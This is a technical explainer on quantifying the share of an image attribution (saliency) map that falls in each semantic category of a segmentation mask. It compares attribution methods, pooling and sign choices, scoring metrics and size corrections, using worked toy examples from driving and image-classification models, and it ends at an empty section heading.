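# Measuring how much of a saliency map falls in each semantic category of a labelled image

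## What is compared when an attribution map is laid over a labelled image?

An attribution map, also called a saliency map, relevance map or heatmap, gives each pixel of an image a score for its influence on one output of a model. Researchers usually display it as colours over the image. A mask is the set of pixels that carry one label, such as road, car or sky. Adding up the scores inside each mask gives one number per category. Researchers use these numbers to examine networks that steer cars or classify photographs, and to find out which kinds of attribution map they can trust.

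*Explaining How a Deep Neural Network Trained with End-to-End Learning* (Bojarski, Choromanski and colleagues, 2017) describes PilotNet, an NVIDIA network that takes an image from a front-facing camera and outputs a steering command. PilotNet is an early end-to-end driving system, which *A Survey of End-to-End Driving* (Tampuu, Matiisen and colleagues, 2020) defines as one in which a neural network makes the main driving decisions. Its training data pair road images with a human driver's steering. In one street scene, its attribution map is bright on the bases of the cars and on the solid and dashed lane lines, but dark on a nearly horizontal crosswalk line. Adding masks for the road, cars, buildings and sky would give every pixel a category as well as an attribution score.

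The category names have to come from outside the network, because it was not trained on any. *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars* (2016), an earlier paper on the same system, shows that the network's early layers detect the outline of an unpaved road, although the driver's steering angle was the only training signal.

Bojarski and colleagues tested whether the bright region affects the steering. They widened it by 30 pixels and slid it sideways while the rest of the picture stayed put. Over 200 images, the steering changed nearly as much as when the whole picture slid, and it changed far less when only the background slid. This is good evidence that the bright region as a whole matters, but it does not separate the effect of cars from that of lane lines. The masks make it possible to measure how much of the influence assigned by the map lies on cars, on road and on sky. These shares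 describe the map, and they describe the network only so far as the map is faithful, meaning that its scores reflect what the output depends on.

Many people compare the map with the image by eye. *Semantic Label Reduction Techniques for Autonomous Driving* (2019) matches the bright regions in the saliency maps of six road pictures to fences, road lines, vehicles, the edge of the sidewalk and the road itself. XPeng's Foundation Model Team (2026), in *TuringPAI*, also compared two versions of a seven-camera driving model by eye. One version tended to have weaker responses on sky, buildings and vegetation, though the pattern varied from camera to camera. Measuring the saliency inside each category's mask would show how much weaker the responses were, and in which cameras.

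### How the maps are made

In what follows, *f* is the chosen output (a class score, say, or a steering angle) and *x<sub>i</sub>* is the value of pixel *i*.

The simplest map is the **gradient**, ∂*f*/∂*x<sub>i</sub>*, which measures how fast the output would change if the pixel's value rose slightly. One backward pass through the network computes it for every pixel. The gradient describes only the effect of small changes to the current image, so a pixel can matter a lot to the output and still have a gradient near zero.

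**Gradient times input** multiplies that derivative by the pixel's value. It began as a way to make the maps sharper, according to *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017). A pixel with value zero always gets a score of zero, even if the network's output depends on it. Preprocessing determines which pixels have that value. *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (Arras, Osman and Samek, 2020) notes that the plain grey background in its images would also have had scores near zero if preprocessing had centred the images on a mean of zero.

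**Integrated gradients** replaces the single derivative with an average. It starts from a baseline picture *x′*, often plain black or a uniform grey, moves in a straight line to the real picture, averages the gradient along the way, and multiplies the result by how far the pixel has moved:

$$R_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

In practice, a sum over many steps approximates the integral. Arras and colleagues used between 300 and 30,000 steps per image to bring the error below one per cent. A pixel that matches the baseline still gets an attribution of zero.

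**Layer-wise relevance propagation** (LRP) starts with the value of the output and distributes it backwards, layer by layer. If neuron *i* contributed *z<sub>i</sub>w<sub>ij</sub>* to the total *z<sub>j</sub>* of a neuron in the layer above, it receives that same fraction of the upper neuron's relevance:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_i w_{ij}}{z_j + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(z_j)}\,R_j$$

The small number ε keeps the division stable. Another common rule counts only positive contributions. The choice of rule matters because the basic version of LRP gives the same map as gradient times input in networks built from ReLU units, which set negative values to zero. *Hidden Conflicts in Neural Networks and Their Implications for Explainability* (2023) recounts this result.

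**Grad-CAM** works at the last convolutional layer, where the network represents the picture as a stack of small grids called feature maps. It weights each feature map by the average gradient of the output over that map, adds the weighted maps together, sets negative values to zero, and stretches the result to the size of the picture. Each grid cell is stretched over many pixels, so it can overlap the masks of more than one category. If an 8 by 8 grid covers a picture of 128 by 128 pixels, each cell covers 256 pixels, and a thin lane line shares its cell with the asphalt around it.

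**Occlusion** replaces a region of the input with a baseline value, reruns the model and measures how much the output changes, so it needs no gradients. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Attribution Predict Risk?*, apply it to driving planners that take in six camera views and return a path. They divide the views into small patches of similar pixels and judge a set of patches by how far the path moves when only those patches remain and how far it moves when only those patches are missing. They then add patches one at a time and score each by the improvement it brings when added. This requires many runs of the model, so they rank groups of neighbouring patches before ranking the patches within each group.

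Bojarski and colleagues used a different method to make PilotNet's map. They averaged the activations in each convolutional layer and multiplied the averages together, from the top layer down to the input image. The calculation doesn't use the derivative of the steering command, so the map shows only where the network responds strongly, which is one reason they needed the sliding test.

### Completeness

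A method satisfies completeness if its pixel scores add up to the model's output, or to the difference between that output and the output for a baseline image. Completeness is also called "summation to delta" or "efficiency", a term from game theory.

Suppose a toy model takes two pixels, *x*<sub>1</sub> = 2 and *x*<sub>2</sub> = 3, and outputs their product, 6. If the baseline is zero for both pixels, the baseline output is 0.

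| Method | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Gradient times input | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| Integrated gradients | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Occlusion, one pixel at a time | 6 | 6 | 12 |

Only integrated gradients gives attributions that sum to the output of 6. Occlusion counts the output twice because removing either pixel reduces it to zero. The gradient assigns 60 per cent of the total to the first pixel, while the other methods assign half.

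LRP shares the completeness property of integrated gradients if each layer passes on exactly the relevance it received, because the pixels' relevances then sum to the output. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) derives completeness from this conservation rule. In the formula above, though, conservation is only approximate. The total *z<sub>j</sub>* includes ε and the bias, a constant that the layer adds to its weighted sum, and their shares of the relevance don't reach any pixel. Gradient times input is complete for ReLU networks without biases, but not in general.

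Grad-CAM does not tie its values to the size of the output, since it averages the gradients, discards the negative values and then interpolates. The step-by-step scores of Yang and colleagues are a partial exception among occlusion methods. If the search ranks every patch, the gains add up to a fixed multiple of the distance between the path planned from the full views and the path planned from blank ones. Each patch's share of that total still depends on when the search ranks it.

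If an attribution method satisfies completeness, "thirty per cent on the road" means thirty per cent of the model's output, or of its difference from the baseline output, as long as positive and negative scores are both counted. Without completeness, it is thirty per cent of a sum that has no particular meaning. Completeness fixes only the total, so two complete methods can assign quite different amounts to the same road. In the toy model, a method that gave 6 to the first pixel and 0 to the second would also be complete.

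### Where the masks come from

Semantic segmentation labels each pixel according to what it shows, so two cars side by side both get the label "car". Every pixel gets a label unless the scheme has a leftover class. There are three ways to obtain the labels.

People can draw the labelled regions by hand, as they did for Cityscapes, a widely used collection of street photographs. *VOLA* (2026), which regroups the Cityscapes classes for a driving model, lists road, sidewalk, terrain, building, fence, pole, traffic light, traffic sign, vegetation and sky, along with people and several kinds of vehicle. Hand labelling is slow, and it limits the measurement to images that someone has already labelled.

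A simulator generates masks from the same scene data it uses to draw the picture, so they take almost no work to make and contain no labelling mistakes. *CARLA* (Dosovitskiy, Ros and colleagues, 2017) presents an open driving simulator that can label the camera picture using twelve classes. Arras and colleagues similarly made masks for pictures of geometric shapes by rendering each scene a second time with the lights off and a different flat colour for every object. The drawback is that the model under study then has to work on rendered pictures.

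A second network can also predict the labels, which is the only practical method for large sets of ordinary photographs. *Learning Where to Attend Like a Human Driver* (2016) used a network trained on Cityscapes to sort the pixels of driving videos into ten categories. Newer segmentation networks accept a list of names and find the regions that match them. In *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025), Hinns and Martens gave one such network twelve names per class of photograph, which they had edited from ChatGPT's proposals. The second network's mistakes affect the result. If it labels a strip of sidewalk as road, the attribution on that strip counts as road, and the error can't be detected from the final number.

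Even with perfect masks, the result depends on which categories the labels use. Cityscapes has a class for sky but none for lane markings, while the 2017 version of CARLA has one for lane markings but none for sky. The bright dashed line in PilotNet's map would count as road in Cityscapes and as its own category in CARLA. A shift of a few pixels in the mask can also change the result, for example by moving the glow at the base of a car between the car and road categories. Hinns and Martens widened all their masks by two pixels because the highest scores tended to lie along the edges of segments and the predicted masks were often a little too tight.

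### Grading a method and describing a model

People do two different things with the resulting number, and the calculation looks identical in both.

Some researchers use this comparison to grade explanation methods, which requires a task where they know beforehand where the evidence lies. Arras and colleagues built theirs from rendered scenes of three to ten simple objects on a plain grey surface, with questions such as what material the tiny cyan sphere is made of. A network that answers correctly should have relied on the sphere, so the attribution should fall there. They ran ten methods on the same trained network and ranked them by how much of each map fell inside the relevant object's mask. If only a tenth of a map's attribution falls on the sphere, that counts against the method.

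Other studies use the share of attribution in each category to describe a model. Chalom (2024), in *The Application of Attribution Methods to Explain an End-To-End Model*, trained six steering networks and combined their Grad-CAM maps with segmentation maps to profile each network as training progressed. Nobody knew beforehand how much of a steering network's attribution should fall on the road, so if the road receives a tenth, that is treated as a finding about the network, on the assumption that the explanation method is reliable.

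We can grade an attribution method only if we know where in the image the evidence is, and we need a method we already trust before we can use it to describe a model. Even if the method has been graded well, the share of the map that falls in a category may not show what the model relies on.

The measurement is about a decade old. In 2015 researchers used photographs from PASCAL VOC, an object recognition benchmark, to measure how much of a classifier's relevance fell on an object's surroundings instead of on the object. A year later, *Learning Where to Attend Like a Human Driver* applied the same kind of measurement to maps of where human drivers look. In 2019 a method called Global Saliency averaged attribution over one segment chosen in advance, such as the ink marks in photographs of skin lesions. Hinns and Martens adopted its definition of the average in 2025 and extended it to tables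 with a row for every named segment in a picture.

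## How is the share of attribution in each category computed?

To get a figure such as "20 per cent on cars", a researcher chooses an output of the network, computes its attribution map, reduces the map to one score per pixel, aligns the map with the masks and adds up the scores in each category. The steps before the addition involve choices, some of which change the result a lot.

### Choosing the output

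An attribution map explains a classifier's score for one class, so someone has to choose the class. Arras and colleagues always chose the network's answer, whether or not it was correct. One of their questions is about the colour of a rubber ball, which is yellow, but the network answered "brown". The ball's share of the attribution rounds to zero under every method. The network appears to have used a small brown cylinder instead, so zero is a sensible result for a map that explains the answer "brown".

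They also used the class score from before the softmax, the final step that turns class scores into probabilities adding up to one. A probability depends on all the class scores, so a pixel can raise the probability of "bus" just by lowering the score for "truck". Before the softmax, lowering the "truck" score doesn't affect the "bus" score. Wang, Fredrikson and Datta (2021) use the same score in their study of image classifiers, *Robust Models Are More Interpretable Because Attributions Look Normal*.

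A steering network has a single output, so there is no class to pick. If a driving model returns a path, the researcher first has to reduce the path to one number, such as how far left or right it ends.

### Pooling the colour channels

Gradient-based methods give each pixel three scores, one for red, one for green and one for blue, while the mask gives it one label. Arras and colleagues found no agreement in the literature on how to combine the three scores into one, so they tried ten rules. Six use the scores as they are, and four set negative scores to zero first.

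Suppose an image has only two pixels. The car pixel has channel scores of 3, −4 and 0, and the sky pixel has 2, 1 and 2.

| Pooling rule | Car pixel | Sky pixel | Car's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum, with a negative result set to zero | 0 | 5 | 0% |
| Absolute value of the sum | 1 | 5 | 17% |
| Sum of absolute values | 7 | 5 | 58% |
| Largest absolute value | 4 | 2 | 67% |
| Square root of the sum of squares | 5 | 3 | 63% |
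| Sum of squares | 25 | 9 | 74% |
| Negatives to zero, then sum | 3 | 5 | 38% |
| Negatives to zero, then largest value | 3 | 2 | 60% |
| Negatives to zero, then root of the sum of squares | 3 | 3 | 50% |
| Negatives to zero, then sum of squares | 9 | 9 | 50% |

(The second group has only four rules because the first three rows give the same result once the negative scores are gone.) The car's share ranges from zero to about three quarters, depending only on the pooling rule.

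Squaring the saliency scores gives high scores more weight but doesn't change how the pixels rank. It therefore changes the attribution share but not a metric that uses only the ranking.

Arras and colleagues kept whichever rule gave each method its best result. For the attribution share, this was a sum of squares, with or without the negative values, and for their ranking score it was the largest absolute value. Choosing a rule this way requires knowing the correct answer, so someone describing a steering network would do better to fix the rule before looking at any results. The tuned shares also can't be compared with shares others computed from plain sums.

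Adding the three channels preserves completeness only if the values keep their signs. Even with a complete attribution method, a share computed from squared values is therefore not a share of the model's output.

Some maps avoid the problem because their scores cannot be negative. In *Restricting the Flow*, Schulz, Sixt and colleagues (2020) add noise to a layer inside the network and measure, in bits, how much information still gets through at each location while the classification stays correct. They add up the bits over that layer's channels.

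### Positive and negative attribution

With a method such as integrated gradients, a positive score means the pixel raised the output relative to the baseline image, and a negative score means the pixel lowered it. If the output is a class score, these are evidence for and against the class. A plain gradient describes only how the output responds to small changes in brightness, so a negative gradient on a dark tyre is not evidence against "car".

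Letting the signs cancel is the only option that keeps completeness, but often little is left after the cancelling. Wang and colleagues computed maps for 1,500 ImageNet photographs on a standard ResNet-50, a common image classifier. Inside the box that people had drawn around the object, they divided the positive attribution by the total of the absolute values:

$$\text{positive percentage} = \frac{\sum_{p \in \text{box}} \max(R_p, 0)}{\sum_{p \in \text{box}} |R_p|}$$

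Here *R<sub>p</sub>* is the signed score of pixel *p*. The average was 0.50 for the plain gradient and 0.51 for integrated gradients. Positive and negative scores had about equal total magnitude on the object the network had recognised, so a signed sum over the box would tend to be close to zero.

Keeping only the positive scores works reasonably well when a network predicts a class, because people usually want to know what supported the answer, but it works badly when the network predicts a steering angle. Suppose right is positive and the baseline image gives an angle of zero. A bend to the right in the road contributes +6 degrees, a car parked on the right contributes −5, and the network steers 1 degree to the right. Keeping only the positive scores would leave out the car, even though it affected the angle almost as much as the road did.

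| Treatment of signs | Road | Car |
|---|---|---|
| Signs cancel | 600% | −500% |
| Positive scores only | 100% | 0% |
| Positive scores only, with left as positive | 0% | 100% |
| Absolute values | 55% | 45% |

The signed shares are useless here because the total is so small, which happens whenever the car drives nearly straight. The positive-only shares depend on which direction the engineers chose to call positive. Absolute values give the same shares under either convention, which is a good reason to use them with steering angles, but they hide that the attributions to the road and the car have opposite signs. Reporting rightward and leftward attribution separately would show this, but would require two numbers per category.

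The shares also depend on whether one takes absolute values before or after summing the scores in each category. Suppose the road's +6 consists of +20 on some pixels and −14 on others, while every pixel on the car is negative. Summing first gives the road 55 per cent, which reflects the net effect of each category. Taking absolute values pixel by pixel gives it 34 out of 39, or 87 per cent. This method counts influence in either direction, but it also counts noise, since small random scores no longer cancel. A large sky can collect a fair amount of attribution from this noise.

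Grad-CAM discards negative values, so its map for a steering angle shows only the regions that push the angle in the positive direction. Running it again with the angle's sign reversed shows the regions that push it in the negative direction.

### Lining up the map with the mask

The mask has to go through the same cropping and resizing as the image. Arras and colleagues had 320 by 480 pixel images and a network that took 128 by 128, so they shrank the masks the same way as the images. Shrinking leaves fractional values along the edges of objects. Arras and colleagues counted every pixel above zero as part of the object, which makes each mask slightly too large.

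This does little harm for a single object on a plain background. But in a street scene, a border pixel could end up in both the car mask and the road mask, and the shares would add up to more than one. Giving each border pixel to the category that fills most of it avoids the double counting. Small categories are the most sensitive to how border pixels are assigned. The smallest target object in their test set covers 40 pixels, and a round object of that size would gain about 25 more if its outline moved out by one pixel.

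Sometimes the saliency map needs enlarging. Schulz and colleagues take their map from a layer partway through the network and interpolate it to the size of the image. They note that a later, coarser layer would make the map blurrier. As with Grad-CAM, blur spreads attribution across category boundaries.

Some pixels have no label, such as those showing the bonnet of the camera car in some datasets. If they hold a tenth of the attribution and we leave them out of the total, every other share rises by a ninth. This is harmless if the paper also reports the amount left out. Otherwise, a reader can't tell whether the model uses the road a little more or the bonnet a lot less.

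A map can also be zero everywhere, which makes the share zero divided by zero. Arras and colleagues got such maps from Grad-CAM and left those images out.

For a whole dataset, one can compute the shares for each image and average them, or sum the attribution in each category over all images and divide by the total. Averaging gives every image the same weight, while summing gives more weight to images with large scores. With either method, a rare category's share depends on how many images contain it, because an image with no traffic sign, for example, has a sign share of zero.

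### Four scores

In the formulas below, *a<sub>p</sub>* ≥ 0 is the pooled score of pixel *p*, *M<sub>c</sub>* is the mask of category *c*, and *N* is the number of pixels.

The **attribution share** is the attribution inside the mask divided by the attribution in the whole image:

$$S_c = \frac{\sum_{p \in M_c} a_p}{\sum_{p=1}^{N} a_p}$$

Arras and colleagues introduced the share of attribution in a category as "relevance mass accuracy". Wang and colleagues count only the positive scores, call the ratio the "energy game", and credit it to *Score-CAM* (2020), which presents a method related to Grad-CAM. If the masks don't overlap and every pixel has a label, the shares of all the categories add up to one.

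The **top-k share** ignores the size of the scores and uses only their order. If *P<sub>k</sub>* is the set of the *k* highest-scoring pixels, then

$$T_c(k) = \frac{|P_k \cap M_c|}{k}$$

When *k* equals the number of pixels in the mask, this is the "relevance rank accuracy" of Arras and colleagues. Schulz and colleagues published the same count in the same year, with a bounding box instead of the mask. Choosing *k* this way suits a test with one target object but is less suitable for comparing categories, because each category then has its own *k*. The results are guaranteed to add up to one only if every category uses the same *k*.

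The **pointing game** asks whether the single highest pixel lies in the mask. Over *I* images, the score is the fraction of hits:

$$G_c = \frac{1}{I}\sum_{i=1}^{I} \mathbf{1}\!\left[\operatorname*{arg\,max}_p a_p^{(i)} \in M_c^{(i)}\right]$$

*Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop* (2016) introduced the pointing game, which averages the top-1 share (the share computed from only the most salient pixel) over images. Always pointing at the centre of a photograph scores well, so a high result should be compared with that baseline.

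**Intersection over union** (IoU) first turns the map into a yes-or-no region by keeping the pixels above a threshold *t*, and then compares that region with the mask:

$$\mathrm{IoU}_c(t) = \frac{|B_t \cap M_c|}{|B_t \cup M_c|}, \qquad B_t = \{p : a_p > t\}$$

Arras and colleagues cite *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2014) for the practice of thresholding a map to locate an object.

Unlike the other measures, IoU is higher when a map covers more of the mask. Suppose a steering network uses only the edges of the road, 40 of its 400 pixels, and all of the attribution lies there. The road's attribution share is 1, but its IoU is 0.1. That penalty makes no sense in most studies of what a model relies on. In *What You See is What You Classify*, Stalder, Perraudin and colleagues (2022) acknowledge that a classifier may need only an animal's face, but they still use IoU as one of several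 scores.

They avoid the threshold by working directly with scores between 0 and 1. The intersection becomes the sum of the smaller of the two values at each pixel (map or mask), and the union the sum of the larger:

$$\mathrm{IoU}_c = \frac{\sum_p \min(a_p, m_p)}{\sum_p \max(a_p, m_p)}$$

where *m<sub>p</sub>* is 1 inside the mask and 0 outside. On 210 photographs from PASCAL VOC, Grad-CAM scored 28.78 per cent for a VGG-16 network. A map that gave every pixel the value 1 scored 33.71 per cent. The second figure is simply the average fraction of the picture that the objects fill, so a map with no information beat Grad-CAM because the objects were large.

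Wang and colleagues compute IoU with a threshold of zero, so every pixel with a positive score counts. Their eight attribution methods all scored between 0.33 and 0.38 on the standard network. If each pixel's score were equally likely to be positive or negative, half the pixels would pass, and the IoU with a box filling half the image would be about one third. With such a low threshold, IoU barely distinguishes one map from another.

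The Python toolkit teex uses other names for its scores. It can threshold the map and compute precision (the fraction of the remaining pixels that lie in the mask), recall (the fraction of the mask that remains) and the F-score, which combines them. Precision is a top-k share with *k* set by the threshold. The toolkit's default score is the area under the ROC curve, which needs no threshold. It equals the chance that a random pixel inside the mask scores higher than a random pixel outside it, with ties counting half.

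These scores may disagree. In *Tutorial INVICTA Spring School 2024*, which introduces the evaluation library Quantus, Hedström (2024) observes that using several metrics often produces conflicting results.

### A scene of 1,000 pixels

An invented street scene shows how large the disagreement can be. It has 1,000 pixels and 1,000 units of attribution, and each category's attribution is spread evenly over that category's pixels.

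| Category | Pixels | Units per pixel | Attribution share | Top-100 share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road | 400 | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0 |
| Building | 200 | 0.75 | 0.15 | 0 |
| Vegetation | 200 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Car | 100 | 2.00 | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| Sky | 80 | 1.50 | 0.12 | 0 |
| Traffic sign | 20 | 1.50 | 0.03 | 0 |

The road has the largest attribution share, twice the car's, partly because it is the largest category. The car's top-100 share is 100%, because its pixels are exactly the 100 with the highest attribution. Both results are correct, since attribution share compares the total attribution in each category, while top-100 share shows where attribution is most intense.

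The highest-scoring pixel is in the car, so the car also wins the pointing game. The IoU requires a threshold, and half of the highest score, here 1 unit, is a simple choice. Only the pixels of the car, the sky and the sign score above it, 200 in all. The IoU is 100/200, or 0.5, for the car and 0.4 for the sky. It is zero for the road because the road's pixels score exactly 1 unit.

The default threshold in teex is 0.01, for maps with values up to 1. If we divide this map by its highest score, all 1,000 pixels pass the threshold. The car's precision is then 0.10, which is only the car's share of the image's area.

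Rank accuracy uses a different *k* for each category. For the road, *k* is 400. The car, sky and sign fill the first 200 places in the ranking and road pixels fill the next 200, so the road scores 0.5. The car scores 1 and every other category scores zero, so the scores add up to 1.5.

The shares should be computed from the raw scores, not from the plotted map, because plotting code often normalises the scores. Zennit's *Visualizing Results*, a documentation page for a Python attribution library, includes a warning that normalisation can greatly change how interpretable a heatmap is. Dividing the map by its maximum leaves all the shares the same, but many plots also subtract the minimum, so that the lowest score becomes zero. In this scene, that takes half a unit from every pixel. Vegetation's share falls from 0.10 to zero, the car's rises from 0.20 to 0.30, and the top-100 share doesn't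 change.

### When one pixel dominates

If we now multiply every score by 0.7 and give the 300 units this frees to one sky pixel, the sky's share becomes 0.7 × 0.12 + 0.30 = 0.384.

| Category | Share before | Share after | Top-100 before | Top-100 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road | 0.40 | 0.280 | 0 | 0 |
| Building | 0.15 | 0.105 | 0 | 0 |
| Vegetation | 0.10 | 0.070 | 0 | 0 |
| Car | 0.20 | 0.140 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
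| Sky | 0.12 | 0.384 | 0 | 0.01 |
| Traffic sign | 0.03 | 0.021 | 0 | 0 |

A single pixel has moved the sky from fourth place to first. It has changed the top-100 share by 0.01, which is the most one pixel can change it, however high its score.

The other two scores do worse than the attribution share. The pointing game now picks the sky instead of the car. Only the one sky pixel now passes a threshold at half the highest score, so the car's IoU drops from 0.5 to zero. Even at the threshold of 0.01, which every pixel passed before, only that pixel now passes. Squaring the scores is worse still and gives the sky more than 99 per cent of the total.

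Schulz and colleagues tested how well attribution methods find the object in 11,849 ImageNet photographs, all with a bounding box covering less than a third of the image. When they summed the attribution inside the box, the plain gradient scored best on ResNet-50, because a few pixels with extreme scores dominated the sum. They rejected that measure and instead selected the highest-scoring pixels, as many as the box contained, and calculated the fraction that fell inside the box. The plain gradient then scored 0.259, the lowest result of any method except random scores, which got 0.167.

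A method that moves from first place to nearly last has clearly gained a lot from its outliers. However, the effect is not universal. Wang and colleagues also summed attribution inside boxes on a ResNet-50, counting only positive scores. The plain gradient got 0.47, below integrated gradients at 0.50 and well below the best methods at about 0.55. They used other photographs and allowed much larger boxes, and either difference could matter, as could the treatment of signs. Arras and colleagues found that the attribution share and the ranking score put their methods in largely the same order, but the share varied more from question to question. For the plain gradient, the share's standard deviation was 0.35, against 0.18 for the ranking score. They explain such gaps by a few pixels outside the target with very high attribution.

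One remedy is to cap the scores before adding them up. In the invented scene, we could lower every score above the tenth-highest to that value, which would return the sky's share to 0.12. But after capping, the result is no longer a share of the output, even with a complete method.

Capping also discounts peaks that may be correct. The brake light of a distant car can cover only five pixels and still be why a driving model slows down. Those five pixels might rightly hold 30 per cent of the attribution, but a top-100 share would give them at most 5 per cent.

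Adding slight noise to the image can help tell the two cases apart. When we compute the map again, a peak on a real brake light should stay roughly where it was, while a peak that jumps elsewhere is more likely to be a quirk of the gradient at that exact image. SmoothGrad averages the gradient over many noisy copies of the image, which tends to weaken stray peaks. In Schulz and colleagues' box test on ResNet-50, SmoothGrad scored 0.439, compared with 0.259 for the plain gradient.

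## How should the share be corrected for the size of the category?

Capping and smoothing deal with stray peaks, but even in a map without stray peaks, a large category tends to get a larger share because it has more pixels. In the 1,000-pixel street scene, the road has 40 per cent of the attribution and 40 per cent of the pixels. A map that gave every pixel the same score would give the road the same share, so the share alone doesn't show that road pixels matter more to the network than other pixels.

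*Lost in Context* (2024) splits each saliency map's total between the object in a photograph and its surroundings, then averages the two shares over a dataset to indicate how important object and context are to a model. These averages are hard to interpret without knowing how much of the image each region covers. If objects cover 30 per cent of the image on average, a uniform map gives the context an average share of 70 per cent.

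### What a uniform map scores

Let *n<sub>c</sub>* be the number of pixels in the mask of category *c*, so that its area share is *A<sub>c</sub>* = *n<sub>c</sub>*/*N*. If every pixel has the same score *a*, the attribution share is

$$S_c = \frac{n_c\,a}{N\,a} = A_c$$

Random scores give the same result on average. If the pixels' scores are positive and drawn independently from the same distribution, each pixel's expected fraction of the total is 1/*N*, so the mask's expected share is *n<sub>c</sub>*/*N*.

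The top-k share has the same chance level. With random scores, each pixel has a *k*/*N* chance of being among the *k* highest, so about *n<sub>c</sub>k*/*N* of the top *k* pixels lie in the mask. Dividing by *k* gives *A<sub>c</sub>* for any *k*. The pointing game is the case where *k* is 1, and its chance level over many images is the category's average area share. In the box test by Schulz and colleagues, random scores gave a result of 0.167, which implies that the boxes covered about a sixth of the picture on average.

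Small details of the scoring code can move the chance level away from the area share. *Playing the network backward* (2026) scores a tie for the highest pixel as a hit if any of the tied pixels lies in the mask. In a uniform map every pixel ties, so it hits every category in every image. Picking one of the tied pixels at random restores the chance level to the area share. Ties also occur in useful maps when scores are capped at the tenth-highest value, which leaves at least ten pixels tied.

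Some code also counts near misses as hits. *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods* (2021) used the pointing game from TorchRay, a software library, with its default tolerance of 15 pixels around the target. In an image of 224 by 224 pixels, this tolerance raises the chance that a random point hits a square target 20 pixels wide from 0.8 per cent, the target's share of the area, to about 4.6 per cent, nearly six times that share. For a target 150 pixels wide, the chance rises from 45 to 64 per cent, which is less than one and a half times the target's share.

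When a mask is widened, the area share has to be calculated from the widened mask. *XC* (2022), for example, measures how much positive attribution lies inside the boxes predicted by a 3D object detector, and enlarges each box by a small margin because pixels on an object's edge often fell outside it. Suppose the traffic sign in the street scene is 5 pixels by 4, which is 2 per cent of the image. Adding a one-pixel margin on each side makes its mask 7 by 6, so a uniform map gives it 4.2 per cent of the attribution. Dividing that by the original 2 per cent would make the uniform map look about twice as concentrated on the sign as it is.

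### Four ways to correct for size

**Attribution density** is the mean score per pixel inside the mask:

$$d_c = \frac{1}{n_c}\sum_{p \in M_c} a_p$$

Pfau, Young and colleagues (2019), in *Global Saliency*, used this size correction for the ink marks on skin lesions. Böhle, Eitel and colleagues (2019), in *Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation for Explaining Deep Neural Network Decisions*, used it for a network that detects Alzheimer's disease in brain scans. They first added up the relevance in each region of a brain atlas, but the sums were highly correlated with the sizes of the regions, so they divided each sum by the region's number of voxels, the three-dimensional equivalent of pixels.

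**Lift** is the attribution share divided by the area share. It also equals the density of the category divided by the density of the whole image:

$$L_c = \frac{S_c}{A_c} = \frac{d_c}{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{p=1}^{N} a_p}$$

A uniform map has a lift of 1 for every category. If the masks cover the image without overlapping, the area-weighted average of the lifts is always 1, because each lift multiplied by its area share equals that category's attribution share, and the attribution shares sum to 1. The lifts therefore cannot all be above 1.

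Kohlbrenner, Bauer and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Best Practice in Explaining Neural Network Decisions with LRP*, use lift under another name. They call the share of positive relevance inside an object's bounding box μ, and define a size-weighted version:

$$\mu = \frac{R_{\text{in}}}{R_{\text{tot}}}, \qquad \mu_w = \mu \cdot \frac{S_{\text{tot}}}{S_{\text{in}}}$$

In their notation, *S*<sub>in</sub> and *S*<sub>tot</sub> are the numbers of pixels in the box and in the image, so *S*<sub>in</sub>/*S*<sub>tot</sub> is the area share of the box. This makes μ<sub>w</sub> the attribution share divided by the area share, which is the lift. The uniform map in their table has a μ<sub>w</sub> of 1.000.

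**The inside-outside ratio** compares the category with the rest of the image, leaving the category itself out of the comparison:

$$Q_c = \frac{\text{density inside } M_c}{\text{density outside } M_c} = \frac{S_c / A_c}{(1 - S_c)/(1 - A_c)}$$

In *Analyzing Classifiers*, Bach, Montavon and colleagues (2015) use the inverse ratio, 1/*Q<sub>c</sub>*. Their outside-inside relevance ratio divides the mean relevance outside an object's bounding box by the mean relevance inside it, so a high value indicates heavy use of context. They caution that a box around a thin, slanted object, such as an aeroplane taking off, also contains a lot of background. With such a box, every score in this section counts that background as part of the object. A pixel mask avoids the problem.

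Kohlbrenner and colleagues chose lift partly to avoid numerical problems with the ratio. If the box fills the whole picture, nothing lies outside it and the ratio is undefined, but the lift is 1. The ratio is infinite if there is no attribution outside the box, and Bach and colleagues' version is infinite if there is none inside.

**The chance-corrected share** subtracts the area share and rescales the result so that the maximum is 1:

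$$K_c = \frac{S_c - A_c}{1 - A_c}$$

We can derive this formula by assuming that a fraction *K* of the attribution goes only to the category, while the rest spreads evenly over the whole image, including the category. The attribution share is then *S* = *K* + (1 − *K*)*A*, and solving for *K* gives the formula. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement between two people who label the same items, corrects for chance in the same way. A negative *K* means that the category has less attribution than a uniform map would give it.

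Here are the results for the street scene:

| Category | Area share | Attribution share | Lift | Inside-outside ratio | Chance-corrected share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road | 0.40 | 0.40 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Building | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.75 | 0.71 | −0.063 |
| Vegetation | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.44 | −0.125 |
| Car | 0.10 | 0.20 | 2.00 | 2.25 | 0.111 |
| Sky | 0.08 | 0.12 | 1.50 | 1.57 | 0.043 |
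| Traffic sign | 0.02 | 0.03 | 1.50 | 1.52 | 0.010 |

(The scene has 1,000 units of attribution on 1,000 pixels, so each density equals the lift.)

The road drops from first place to fourth, and the car now leads under all three corrections. The car's inside-outside ratio is higher than its lift because lift divides by the whole-image average, which includes the car's own bright pixels. Car pixels have 2 units each, the average pixel has 1, and the average pixel outside the car has 800/900, or 0.89.

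Lift measures how bright a category's pixels are, so the sky and the sign, which are equally bright, have the same lift. The chance-corrected share also depends on the category's size, and it is more than four times as large for the sky as for the sign. The sky has 40 more units of attribution than it would in a uniform map, and the sign has 10 more.

### Ceilings

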